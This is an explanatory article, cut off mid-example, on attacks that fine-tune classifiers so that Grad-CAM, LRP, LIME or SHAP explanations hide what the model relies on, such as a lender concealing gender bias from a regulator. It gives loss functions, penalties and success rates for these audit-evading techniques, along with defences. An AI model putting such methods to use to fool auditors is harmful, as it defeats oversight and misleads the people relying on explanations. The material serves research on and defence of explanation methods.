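# Model manipulation attacks on explanations: changing what a model appears to rely on across many inputs

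## What does it mean to attack explanations through the model?

Explanation methods report why a machine learning model gave a certain output. Most produce a feature attribution, which scores the relevance of each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table). A model manipulation attack changes the model's parameters or architecture so that these scores change for many inputs at once. In the most common version, the predictions stay almost the same, so ordinary performance tests don't detect the attack. The attacker can influence the model, its training or its training data, and deceives people who read the explanations, such as auditors, customers or security analysts.

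Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' gender to decide on loans. Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning it may not count in the decision, and a regulator must approve the model before it goes into service. The regulator submits applications to the model, computes feature attributions for its outputs and checks how high gender ranks. Instead of removing gender from the model, a dishonest lender can change the model so that gender receives a low relevance score. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe an adversary in this situation, who wants to deploy a biased classifier, must let customers and regulators query it, and will probably not get approval if they detect the bias. One of their test cases uses the German Credit data, which covers about 1,000 loan applicants, 69 per cent of them men, and a classifier that predicts from gender alone. *Rule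 of Thumb* (2026) uses the same data and gender rule to test whether a newer explanation method withstands the attack.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a similar case, in which the developer of an income-prediction system finds a bias and hides it instead of fixing it. They point out that a regulator can check accuracy more easily than fairness. The regulator can measure accuracy by running the model on held-out data with known answers, but has no such answers for fairness and must rely on the model's explanation. Comparing it with the original model's explanation would reveal the manipulation, but only the developer has the original explanation.

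The lender is hypothetical, but financial supervisors do rely on explanations of this kind. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. They cite a British survey in which the explanation techniques financial institutions used most were feature importance and SHAP, a method introduced below. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Indian central bank's code requires lenders to state in writing their main reasons for rejecting an application. A table in the same work recommends SHAP to auditors and also marks it as manipulable.

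### A classifier, its scores and its gradient

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Its input is x = (x₁, …, x_d), which for a loan application means the d entries on the form. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights and biases learned in training, while the designer chooses the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections. The network computes a score for each possible class, and f(x; θ) is the list of these scores. The predicted class, F(x; θ), is the one with the highest score. If the lender's model gives an application 0.7 for "grant" and 0.3 for "refuse", it predicts "grant".

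The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of d numbers, one for each feature, and each number states how fast the score changes when that feature alone moves a little. Suppose the score for "grant" were simply

0.5 · income − 0.3 · debt + 0.9 · gender,

with income and debt on a common scale and gender coded as 0 or 1. The gradient is then (0.5, −0.3, 0.9) for every applicant, and anybody can read the bias off it. A deep network has no single list of this sort. Its gradient varies from one applicant to the next and describes the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of that applicant. (Training uses gradients too, but with respect to θ: they show in which direction to adjust the parameters.)

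An explanation method takes the input and the model and returns relevance scores, r = h(x; θ). Five methods appear often in the literature on attacks. Simple gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP are internal explanation methods, which use the network's weights, gradients or activations. LIME and SHAP are query-only methods, which use only the model's outputs for the inputs they submit.

*Simple gradients* takes the gradient of the predicted class's score and drops the signs. For an image, the result is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. It tends to look speckled because the gradients of deep networks are noisy.

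*Grad-CAM* suits convolutional networks, which process images in layers that preserve the picture's layout. It uses the activation maps of a late layer, each a coarse grid that records where a learned pattern occurs in the image. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a smooth, rather blurry heatmap.

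*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) sends the output score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides the score it receives among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. The values that reach the input are the attribution, and they may be negative for features that count against the class.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the outputs. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

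*SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also works from altered copies, but it divides the prediction among the features by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an insurance example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a customer learns that driving history accounted for 40 per cent of the premium, vehicle type for 30 and location for 20.

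All five need shortcuts to compress the behaviour of a complicated function into a short list of numbers. Noppel's doctoral dissertation surveying the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), identifies these shortcuts as the weakness. An attacker who knows the shortcut can exploit it to separate the explanation from how the model reaches its decision.

### Changing the input or changing the model

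Since the explanation h depends on both the input x and the model's parameters θ, an attacker can falsify it by changing either one. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) write the false explanation as h(x′; θ) when the input is changed and h(x; θ′) when the model is changed.

Input manipulation came first. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed it as a search for a small perturbation δ of one given image x:

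maximise D( h(x; θ), h(x + δ; θ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and F(x + δ; θ) = F(x; θ).

D measures how different the two explanations are. The first condition keeps the change invisible to the eye, and the second keeps the predicted class the same. The attack takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D fastest, and for many images it moves the highlighted region to a part of the picture that no human would think relevant. This is possible because a typical network is built from linear pieces joined at creases, like a folded sheet of paper. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a small step across a crease hardly changes the height of the sheet, which is the score, but abruptly changes its slope, which is what gradient-based attributions measure.

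Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit this work with the first adversarial attack on explanations. The work circulated as a preprint from 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2019. Also in 2019, Heo and colleagues asked whether explanations could be attacked by changing the model instead of the input, and called this "adversarial model manipulation". By November of that year, Slack and colleagues had developed an attack on LIME and SHAP. Research on single-input attacks has continued, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends these attacks to models that handle images and text together.

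In a model manipulation the attacker leaves x alone and looks for new parameters θ′ such that, for the inputs x in some large set X,

h(x; θ′) differs from h(x; θ), while F(x; θ′) = F(x; θ) for nearly all of them.

Baniecki and Biecek write the two attacks in the same notation, where they differ in the object that changes and in the phrase "for all x in X". An attacker computes a perturbation δ from the gradients at one image, and it usually won't work on another. The parameters θ′ are used to calculate every explanation of the model. The attacker finds them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, with a term for the desired explanation added to the training objective. The effect spreads to inputs the attacker has never seen because the network learns a regularity from its training examples and applies it to new ones, as it does in classification. Heo and colleagues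 fine-tuned on the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the false explanations carried over to the whole validation set, which they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

Perturbing inputs also takes extra computation for every batch. Noppel reports that crafting perturbations for a batch of 10 images, against a small image classifier explained with Grad-CAM, takes about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 25 hours, and an operator waiting for an answer would notice the delay on even one batch. Manipulating the model takes extra computation only once, during fine-tuning, after which producing a false explanation takes no more computation than producing a true one.

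Control of the inputs probably matters most to the lender. Input manipulation requires someone to alter each input before it reaches the model, which the lender can't do if the regulator chooses the test applications. Some attackers search for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works on many inputs, but someone must still add it to each input. Manipulating the model avoids this problem because the lender doesn't have to do anything more once the regulator has the model.

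### What the attacker controls

How much an attacker can do depends on what they can access. Noppel divides this access into levels. Apart from the inputs, these range from the training data, through the model's weights and architecture, to the entire system around the model.

In data poisoning, an attacker with access only to the *training data* alters records or labels and waits for someone else to train a model on them. The method is indirect because the victim's ordinary training procedure must produce the false explanations. Noppel regards its use against explanations as largely unexplored.

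An attacker with access to the *weights* can set the parameters but has to keep the architecture that the victim expects. This attacker could be a company that trains models for clients, anyone who publishes a trained model for download, or an intruder who swaps one model file for another. The victim can open the model, count its layers and run any explanation method on it.

An attacker who controls the *whole architecture* does not have that restriction. They can build a different network from scratch and add components that serve only to deceive, as long as the finished model still passes the victim's performance tests.

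An attacker who controls the *entire system* controls the software that issues predictions and explanations, so the explanation need not come from the model that made the decision. In one scheme that Noppel describes, the attacker trains a set of unbiased stand-in models, lets the biased model decide, and then returns the explanation of the stand-in whose prediction is closest to the biased model's. Noppel also places the construction of Slack and colleagues at this level, because it combines a biased classifier with an innocuous one and switches between them depending on the input.

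The levels do not form a strict order. The owner of a system can overwrite everything it prints but may be unable to change the data on which another firm trains. Which level applies also depends on who computes the explanations. Our lender owns the whole system and could forge every explanation it issues. But if the regulator obtains the weights and computes the attributions on its own machines, forged explanations are useless and the lender has to hide the deception in the model. Attackers also differ in what they know, particularly whether they know which explanation method the victim will run.

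### What the attacker wants

The lender wants to change the explanations without changing the decisions. This is a prediction-preserving attack. Such attacks include fairwashing, the use of misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

Other attackers want a wrong prediction. Suppose someone has hidden behaviour in an image classifier that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a small pattern known to the attacker. Saliency maps tend to highlight the trigger, and some defences use this to detect the attack. In an explanation-preserving attack, the attacker therefore aims to pair the false prediction with the heatmap that the original model would have produced for the image without the trigger.

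A dual attack changes the prediction and the explanation together. Noppel and colleagues use malware detection to show why an attacker might need to change both. If a manipulated detector labels a malicious program "benign" but keeps the original explanation, the analyst sees "benign" next to a list of malicious features. The attacker is better off if the explanation lists harmless features that match the label.

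An attacker who wants to change the explanation must also choose what it should become. The target can be one fixed pattern for every input, such as a square in the corner of the image. It can be any explanation that is far from the original. Or it can depend on the original, as when the attacker inverts each heatmap so that relevant regions look irrelevant. Noppel treats these separately because they are different optimisation problems, and success at one does not show that the others are feasible.

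### Accuracy and agreement rate

"The predictions stay the same" can mean two things. The accuracy of a model is the share of test inputs for which the predicted class is the correct one. The agreement rate of two models, also known as fidelity, is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class, right or wrong:

agreement rate = share of inputs x with F(x; θ) = F(x; θ′).

Noppel turns each into a condition with a tolerance ε. A manipulated model is ε-accurate if its test accuracy is at most ε below that of an honestly trained reference model. Two models are ε-agreeing if they predict different classes on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

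Take ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay and five of whom would not.

| | Applicants 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | grant | grant | refuse | refuse | |
| Original model | refuse | grant | refuse | refuse | 8 of 10 |
| Manipulated model | grant | grant | refuse | grant | 8 of 10 |

Both models are right in eight out of ten cases, so accuracy does not distinguish them. But they agree on only six applicants. The original model grants three loans, and the manipulated one grants seven.

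Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. Two models that are each 80 per cent accurate may agree on as few as 60 per cent of inputs. They must agree wherever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the sum of their accuracies minus one, here 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. For two models with 95 per cent accuracy, the minimum is 90 per cent. High agreement does guarantee similar accuracy, because accuracies can differ only through inputs on which the predictions differ. Models that agree on 99 per cent of a test set therefore have accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

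Whether an attacker needs to preserve accuracy or agreement with the original model depends on what the victim can compare. Noppel considers accuracy the more reasonable measure in most scenarios, because the victim usually receives one model and has no other to compare it with. Agreement becomes important when the attacker replaces a model already in service. For example, a lender needs good accuracy when it submits a new model for approval, but if it swaps the model a year later and the regulator has a file of past decisions, the new model needs to reproduce those decisions, including the mistakes.

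An agreement rate also applies only to the inputs on which it was measured. Noppel distinguishes agreement around a single input from agreement over all possible inputs, and an audit that uses past applications measures neither. Those applications lie on or near the data manifold, the small region of the input space that contains realistic data. Two loan models can agree on all past applications and still give different answers for combinations of income, debt and age that no applicant has ever had.

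## How can fine-tuning change every explanation and leave accuracy almost intact?

Many settings of a network's parameters give nearly the same predictions but can produce different explanations. Ordinary training scores only the predictions, so it does not favour the settings with truthful explanations. Heo and colleagues exploited this by fine-tuning image classifiers on an objective that rewards both correct predictions and false explanations.

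### The objective

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what its trainer wants. Heo and colleagues used

loss(θ′) = C(θ′) + λ · P(θ′),

where θ′ stands for the parameters that the fine-tuning adjusts. C is the usual classification loss, called cross-entropy. For each training image it takes the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and returns minus its logarithm, so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. P is a penalty on the explanations, and it is small when the heatmaps look the way the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much classification loss the attacker will accept in exchange for a lower penalty.

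At each step the network classifies a batch of training images. The attacker's software runs the explanation method on every image, for the correct class, and computes the penalty from the heatmaps. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Some penalties compare the new heatmaps with the original ones, so the attacker keeps a frozen copy of the original parameters θ. The attacker delivers only the new weights and leaves the explanation method unchanged. A regulator who runs Grad-CAM on the delivered model gets the false heatmap.

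### Four penalties

Three of the penalties make explanations uninformative, which Heo and colleagues call passive fooling. The fourth, active fooling, makes the explanation highlight the wrong object.

*Location fooling* draws every heatmap towards one fixed picture, the mask m:

P = average over images of (1/d) · Σⱼ ( hⱼ(x; θ′) − mⱼ )².

Here hⱼ is the relevance of pixel j, and d is the number of values in the heatmap. The mask is 1 where the attacker wants high relevance and 0 elsewhere. In the main experiments, the 1s formed a frame along the edge of the image, one seventh of the width on each side, so the network would appear to rely on the border of every photograph. The same formula can hide a model's reliance on a column in a table. Heo and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult data, a set of census records used for predicting income, and found with LRP that it relied heavily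 on race and sex. They then fine-tuned it with a mask that was zero for both columns. LRP no longer showed the bias, and accuracy was essentially the same.

*Top-k fooling* has no target picture. It takes the set T(x) of pixels that had the highest k per cent of relevance scores in the original heatmap, and pushes their scores towards zero:

P = average over images of Σ |hⱼ(x; θ′)|, summed over the pixels j in T(x).

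The relevance may go anywhere else, as long as it leaves the pixels that used to matter most.

*Centre-of-mass fooling* moves the balance point of the heatmap. For a single row of pixels the balance point is M(h) = Σ j·hⱼ / Σ hⱼ, and the penalty is

P = − average over images of | M(h(x; θ′)) − M(h(x; θ)) |.

A row of four pixels with relevance 0, 1, 3, 0 has its balance point at (2·1 + 3·3)/4 = 2.75. If the attack changes these values to 3, 1, 0, 0, the balance point moves to (1·3 + 2·1)/4 = 1.25 and the penalty falls from 0 to −1.5. Because of the minus sign, the loss keeps falling as the distance grows, so fine-tuning pushes the highlighted area as far from its original position as the classification term allows.

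*Active fooling* swaps the explanations of two classes, a and b. Most explanation methods can produce a heatmap for any class, including one the network did not predict. If an image contains an elephant and a fire engine, the heatmap for "elephant" should cover the animal and the heatmap for "fire engine" the vehicle. Writing h_a and h_b for the two heatmaps, the penalty is

P = average over images of (1/2d) · ( ‖h_a(x; θ′) − h_b(x; θ)‖² + ‖h_b(x; θ′) − h_a(x; θ)‖² ),

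where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all pixels. It reaches zero when the new heatmap for each class equals the old heatmap for the other.

Photographs containing both objects are rare, so Heo and colleagues made 1,300 composites, each a two-by-two grid of elephant and fire engine pictures in varying positions. They fine-tuned on 1,100 of these and tested on the other 200. They computed the swap penalty only on the composites and the classification loss only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They considered this separation key to keeping the network accurate.

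### Why the training needs second derivatives

To lower the penalty, the software must know how a heatmap changes when a weight changes. With simple gradients the heatmap is already a derivative of the score. Its rate of change with respect to the weights is therefore a derivative of a derivative:

∂h/∂θ = ∂²f / ∂x ∂θ (leaving aside the dropped signs).

Grad-CAM leads to the same situation, because it weights its activation maps by gradients.

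Most image networks make this awkward. Their neurons use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and a straight line with slope 1 for positive z. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the crease, where it does not exist. A network with one neuron is enough to see the consequence. Let the score be

f(x) = v · max(0, w·x + b).

The slope of the score is v·w where the neuron is active and 0 where it is inactive. The crease between the two regions lies at x = −b/w. An attacker could change the explanation of an input by adjusting b until the crease passes over that input and the slope jumps from v·w to 0. Until then, the slope's derivative with respect to b is zero, so gradient descent has no signal that moving b would help.

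Noppel and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU during fine-tuning with a smooth function, Softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·z)).

Its graph looks like ReLU's with the crease rounded off, and a larger β makes the bend tighter. The slope of the one-neuron network now rises gradually from 0 to v·w as the input crosses the bend. Any change in b changes the slope a little, so gradient descent can adjust the slope through b. After fine-tuning, Noppel and colleagues put ReLU back, so the victim receives the architecture it expects. They measure predictions and explanations on this restored network.

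The substitution helps the attack but isn't always necessary. In the example, the slope v·w still varies with v and w wherever the neuron is active, so gradient descent can change the explanation to some extent even with ReLU. Heo and colleagues describe no smoothing in their experiments.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Heo and colleagues attacked VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three convolutional networks that were standard choices at the time. Each sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The team fine-tuned pretrained copies on the ImageNet training images and measured accuracy on the full validation set of 50,000. They measured the success of the three passive attacks on 10,000 random validation images.

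They counted an attack on an image as successful if a score derived from the penalty fell within a set interval. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded, followed by the network's top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. Each row shows how well the attack fooled the method it targeted.

| Attack and targeted method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
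|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – / 72.4 | – / 76.1 | – / 74.4 |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 / 71.5 | 97.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 73.7 |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 / 71.8 | 83.2 / 73.0 | 26.6 / 72.5 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 / 72.1 | 99.9 / 74.7 | 98.3 / 73.1 |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 / 71.6 | 61.5 / 73.7 | 53.8 / 72.3 |
| Centre of mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 / 70.6 | 67.3 / 74.7 | 72.7 / 72.4 |
| Centre of mass, LRP | 99.9 / 70.4 | 63.3 / 73.4 | 51.9 / 72.8 |

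Seventeen of the eighteen attacks succeeded on more than half of the images. The exception was location fooling of LRP on DenseNet121. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes, fell by about one point.

The success rates depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose by watching the heatmaps change during fine-tuning and judging when they looked fooled. For location fooling, an image counted if its average squared distance from the mask was at most 0.2. That seems fair, since a blank heatmap would score about 0.49 (the frame covers 24/49 of the image) and a uniform heatmap of 0.5 would score 0.25. The test for centre-of-mass fooling was easier, because the balance point only had to move by a tenth of the image's diagonal. A reviewer of the conference submission argued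 that directly comparing the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, for instance by rank correlation, would have been clearly better.

Heo and colleagues don't report how often the original and manipulated networks agree, and the rate can't be calculated from the accuracy figures alone. For ResNet50 under location fooling of Grad-CAM, the two accuracies imply agreement on at least 76.1 + 74.2 − 100 = 50.3 per cent of images. The true rate is probably far higher, because the fine-tuning starts from the original weights and changes them in small steps.

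Swapping two explanations proved harder than making them uninformative. Here Heo and colleagues did use rank correlation, counting a swap as successful if the new heatmap for one class correlated more strongly with the other class's old heatmap than with its own, by a margin of at least 0.5. On VGG19, fine-tuning against LRP succeeded for about 95 per cent of the 200 composites. On ResNet50, the same attack succeeded for about a third, while the version aimed at Grad-CAM succeeded for 76 per cent of elephants and 87.5 per cent of fire engines. On DenseNet121, almost every success rate was zero, even though the team gave the penalty more weight there than in any other run. They suggest that the threshold was too strict for this network, since some of its heatmaps did spread onto the wrong object, and that more complex models may resist the swap. The three networks differ in too many respects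 to show which property explains the results.

Heo and colleagues also checked whether the accuracy loss was concentrated on the two swapped classes, and concluded that it was spread over all 1,000. Their figures mostly support this, but in the run where the swap worked best, VGG19 with LRP, top-5 accuracy on fire engines fell from 94 to 78 per cent. That is only eight of the 50 fire engine images in the validation set, but it may be a real side effect. As one reviewer noted, the evidence for swapping is narrow in any case, because it covers a single pair of classes and only composite images.

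### Transfer to other explanation methods

An attacker may not know which explanation method the victim will run, so Heo and colleagues tested each manipulated network with methods that the penalty had not targeted. The results varied by method and network. Location fooling aimed at LRP also fooled simple gradients on 66.8 per cent of images for VGG19, 81.1 per cent for ResNet50 and 88.2 per cent for DenseNet121. Location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM fooled LRP on at most 5.8 per cent of images. It had no effect on simple gradients for VGG19 and ResNet50, but fooled them on 92.1 per cent of images for DenseNet121.

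Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to the methods' shared reliance on gradients, but do not explain why it is uneven. Because it is uneven, a regulator can sometimes detect the manipulation by running a second method. For example, a regulator who runs both LRP and Grad-CAM would usually notice that only the Grad-CAM heatmaps favour the border. An attacker could respond by adding a penalty for each method, which Heo and colleagues did not try.

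### Has the model's reasoning changed as well?

One objection to calling these explanations false is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network may really have begun to classify elephants by the edge of the picture. The new heatmap would then be correct.

Heo and colleagues answered with a pixel-removal test called AOPC, the area over a curve that tracks the prediction. The test destroys the image's pixels in order of their relevance in the heatmap, starting with the highest. If the heatmap highlights the pixels the network depends on, the class score drops quickly and the area is large. The baseline removes pixels in random order.

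The pixel-removal test used 10,000 validation images and compared the original DenseNet121 with a copy manipulated by top-k fooling of Grad-CAM. When pixels were removed in the order given by the original network's heatmaps, the two networks had almost identical score curves. When the order came from the manipulated network's heatmaps, both networks' scores dropped more slowly than when pixels were removed at random. The manipulated network thus still depended on the pixels that the original heatmaps marked, while its own heatmaps highlighted pixels that mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

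This is good evidence for that network and that attack. Heo and colleagues did not report the test for the other networks or for the border and swap attacks, and the results could differ there. One reviewer remained undecided on the general point and asked how anyone could know that the representation reaching the final classifier contained no information from outside the highlighted area.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) reject tests of this kind for their own study of the attack. They argue that such tests measure how a network responds to altered pixels, whereas the attack manipulates activations and preserves predictions only on natural images. Images with holes in them are not natural, but this makes Heo and colleagues' result somewhat stronger evidence on whether the reasoning changed, because the two networks reacted alike even to images that neither had been trained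 on.

### Attempts to disturb the attack

Small random noise can expose some manipulated inputs, because their effect depends on a finely tuned perturbation. Heo and colleagues ran a similar test on a manipulated model, adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 with location-fooled LRP. As the noise increased, the model's accuracy declined in much the same way as the original network's, and the success rate of the fooling did not change radically. The false explanations evidently didn't depend on finely tuned weights. A reviewer also asked whether further training on the ordinary objective would remove them, which is closer to what a suspicious customer might do, but the published experiments don't include that test.

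Adversarial training did not protect the network either. This technique trains a network on deliberately perturbed images so that small changes to an input no longer alter its prediction. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet50, then continued that training while applying location fooling to Grad-CAM. Accuracy held steady on clean and perturbed images, but the heatmaps moved to the border. They show example heatmaps but give no success rate.

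SmoothGrad was the only method that was hard to fool. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the simple gradient for each copy and averages the results. When Heo and colleagues applied location fooling to VGG19, the model lost about 10 per cent of top-5 accuracy before the SmoothGrad heatmaps looked convincingly fooled, compared with about one point in the other attacks. An attacker who wants to fool a single gradient needs to change the slope of the score at only one point per image, but fooling an average means changing it throughout a neighbourhood, which leaves less room to preserve the predictions.

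One reviewer considered this result very important because it suggests that some explanation methods withstand manipulation better than others. But it comes from one network and a penalty that targeted simple gradients. An attacker who put SmoothGrad itself into the penalty might sacrifice less accuracy.

### Hiding a single column

An explanation that highlights the border of every photograph would make many auditors suspicious, and one of the reviewers asked whether passive fooling had any realistic use. The lender, however, only needs one column of the table, gender, to look unimportant, and the regulator hopes to see an explanation that doesn't rank gender near the top.

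Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, designed a penalty for this case. Their loss is

loss = C + (α/n) · Σᵢ | ∂C/∂xᵢⱼ |,

where j is the column to hide, i runs over the n people in the training data, and α plays the part of λ. For each person the penalty asks how fast the classification loss would change if the entry in column j moved a little, and it drives that rate towards zero. If α is too small, the explanations hardly change. If it is far too large, the network ignores every column and gives everyone the same answer.

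Unlike that of Heo and colleagues, this objective does not include a particular explanation method. Dimanov and colleagues expected that a low gradient would lower the column's rank under many methods, and tested six: simple gradients; gradients multiplied by the input; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input; guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network; a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients; and LIME, the only one of the six that works purely from the model's outputs.

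They ran the attack on ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The datasets were Adult, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. The models were simple networks with up to nine hidden layers of 100 neurons.

The most detailed results are for gender in the Adult data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 for the most important column to 13 for the least. The attack moved gender's average rank from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME, from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP, and from 6.6 to 12.6 under simple gradients. Before the attack, LIME placed gender among the five most important columns for about 4,000 people. Afterwards, LIME did so for 29 people and SHAP for almost nobody. The effect also appeared on test data not used in the fine-tuning.

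Dimanov and colleagues also counted how often the original and the modified model disagreed, which lets us compare accuracy with agreement. These are their averages on test data for four of the ten combinations:

| Data and hidden column | Change in accuracy (points) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, marital status | −2.3 | 92.6% |
| Adult, gender | −2.7 | 89.7% |
| German Credit, gender | −4.2 | 84.1% |
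| COMPAS, race | −2.7 | 81.6% |

On COMPAS, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.7 points but changed the predictions for nearly one defendant in five. Across all ten combinations, the original and fine-tuned models disagreed on 7 to 19 per cent of the test data. A regulator with a file of past decisions would notice disagreement on this scale.

### Did the unfairness survive?

The attack makes a column look unimportant, but fairwashing also requires the model to remain unfair. Dimanov and colleagues calculated six measures of unfairness before and after the attack. One was demographic parity, which requires a model to grant loans to the same share of each group. Another was equal opportunity, which requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who deserve a loan. Some models became more unfair, some less, and some stayed about the same, so the attack does not reliably preserve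 a bias while hiding it. Because the protected column looked negligible in all of these cases, its apparent unimportance does not show whether a model is fair.

That link is weak even without an attack. Dimanov and colleagues construct an example with five people and a model that doesn't use age. The model denies a loan to the only young person, who deserves one. Of the four older people, it approves only the two who deserve a loan. The approval rate among deserving applicants is therefore 0% for the young and 100% for the old, the worst possible result for equal opportunity, yet a truthful explanation would still give age a relevance of zero. The unfairness comes from another column whose values differ between the two groups.

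Dimanov and colleagues think the modified models still used the hidden column. For comparison, they trained models with that column set to the same value for everyone, so that it carried no information. The modified models were more accurate than these and close to the originals, which suggests the column still affected their predictions. A penalty on gradients doesn't rule this out. For example, a model can give a score of 0.3 to every applicant with gender 0 and 0.8 to every applicant with gender 1, yet have a zero gradient with respect to gender at both values, if the score rises only between them, at values such as 0.5 that no applicant has.

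The LIME results complicate this account. LIME's altered copies include changes of gender, so it should detect a large step between 0 and 1. After the modification, gender ranked somewhat higher under LIME than under the other five methods, which fits a hidden step, but its rank still fell a long way. Probably the modified models relied on gender less than before, and the explanations missed part of the reliance that remained. Plots by Dimanov and colleagues of the average output against the protected column also show that the response to that column could change substantially.

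### Newer networks

VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 date from 2014 to 2016, and the networks Dimanov and colleagues used were small even for 2020. In the closest recent repetition, Piland and colleagues applied a border attack to four networks pretrained on ImageNet: DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design ideas from transformers. A heatmap much more concentrated or diffuse than usual could look odd, so they sized the border to match the typical spread of heatmaps from models trained with human guidance. For DenseNet, the border covered 28 of the heatmap's 49 cells. The attack took a single pass through the training data, about five hours per network on one graphics card.

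Piland and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 images, with relevance scaled from 0 to 1. For Grad-CAM it was 0.10 on DenseNet, 0.23 on ResNet, 0.25 on Inception and 0.11 on ConvNeXt. A value of 0.25 would result if every pixel changed by half of the full scale. The attack still changes explanations on ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network. It is less clear whether the attack preserves accuracy, because the paper does not report accuracy after fine-tuning for these four networks.

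Grad-CAM is easy to fool partly because it uses the gradient of a single class score, which an attacker can change without changing the classifier's probabilities. The classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If an attacker adds the same quantity g(x) to the score of every class, all the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of g, which the attacker can shape at will.

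Piland and colleagues propose explaining the class's score minus the average score of all the other classes, so that g cancels out. On unmanipulated networks, the resulting heatmaps are practically identical to Grad-CAM's. On manipulated networks, the difference between the heatmaps before and after the attack fell to 0.05 for DenseNet, 0.06 for ResNet and 0.04 for Inception. For ConvNeXt, the newest of the four networks, it was 0.12, no better than with plain Grad-CAM, so the attack there must have worked largely in some other way.

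Piland and colleagues did report accuracy for their second experiment, in which networks had to tell photographs of real irises from printouts, patterned contact lenses and other imitations, with seven classes in all. They trained one group of networks with a penalty that drew the heatmaps towards regions that experts had marked as important, and another with a penalty that drew them towards the border. The first group reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and the second reached 97.7 per cent.

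Many researchers train models with expert-marked regions to stop them from relying on irrelevant backgrounds, and the training objective has the same form as the attacker's. Noppel warns that such guidance may accidentally produce forged explanations, in which the heatmap moves to the right place while the model still uses the background. If a network can learn to display a meaningless border in its heatmap without losing accuracy, a heatmap that covers the right region after this training is weak evidence that the network uses that region.

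No one appears to have published a test of the fine-tuning attack on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let the patches exchange information, by late 2026. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* shows that changing the image can change their explanations. It attacked three versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, using heatmaps of how closely each patch matches a description. On ImageNet, the most highlighted patches before and after the attack overlapped by only 45 to 55 per cent, while no class probability changed by more than 0.004. The attack did not change the model's parameters, so it does not show whether fine-tuning could produce the same effect for every image at once.

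## Why can two models agree on the data and have different explanations?

Fine-tuning can change a model's explanations with little loss of accuracy because real data cover only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways, such as an object's position, size and slant. They lie on or near the data manifold, which is like a thin curved sheet inside the larger space. From any image on the sheet, some directions lead to other realistic images and the rest lead off the sheet.

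Training compares the model's scores with the correct labels only at points on the sheet. This constrains how the score changes along the sheet, but not in directions that leave it. The gradient includes the slope in every direction, so training may leave most of the gradient undetermined.

Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the employer and once from the tax office, and the two figures always match. All the data then satisfy x₁ = x₂. Let the original model be

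f(x) = 3·x₂, with gradient (0, 3).

The lender adds 3·(x₁ − x₂), which is zero for every applicant:

3·x₂ + 3·(x₁ − x₂) = 3·x₁, with gradient (3, 0).

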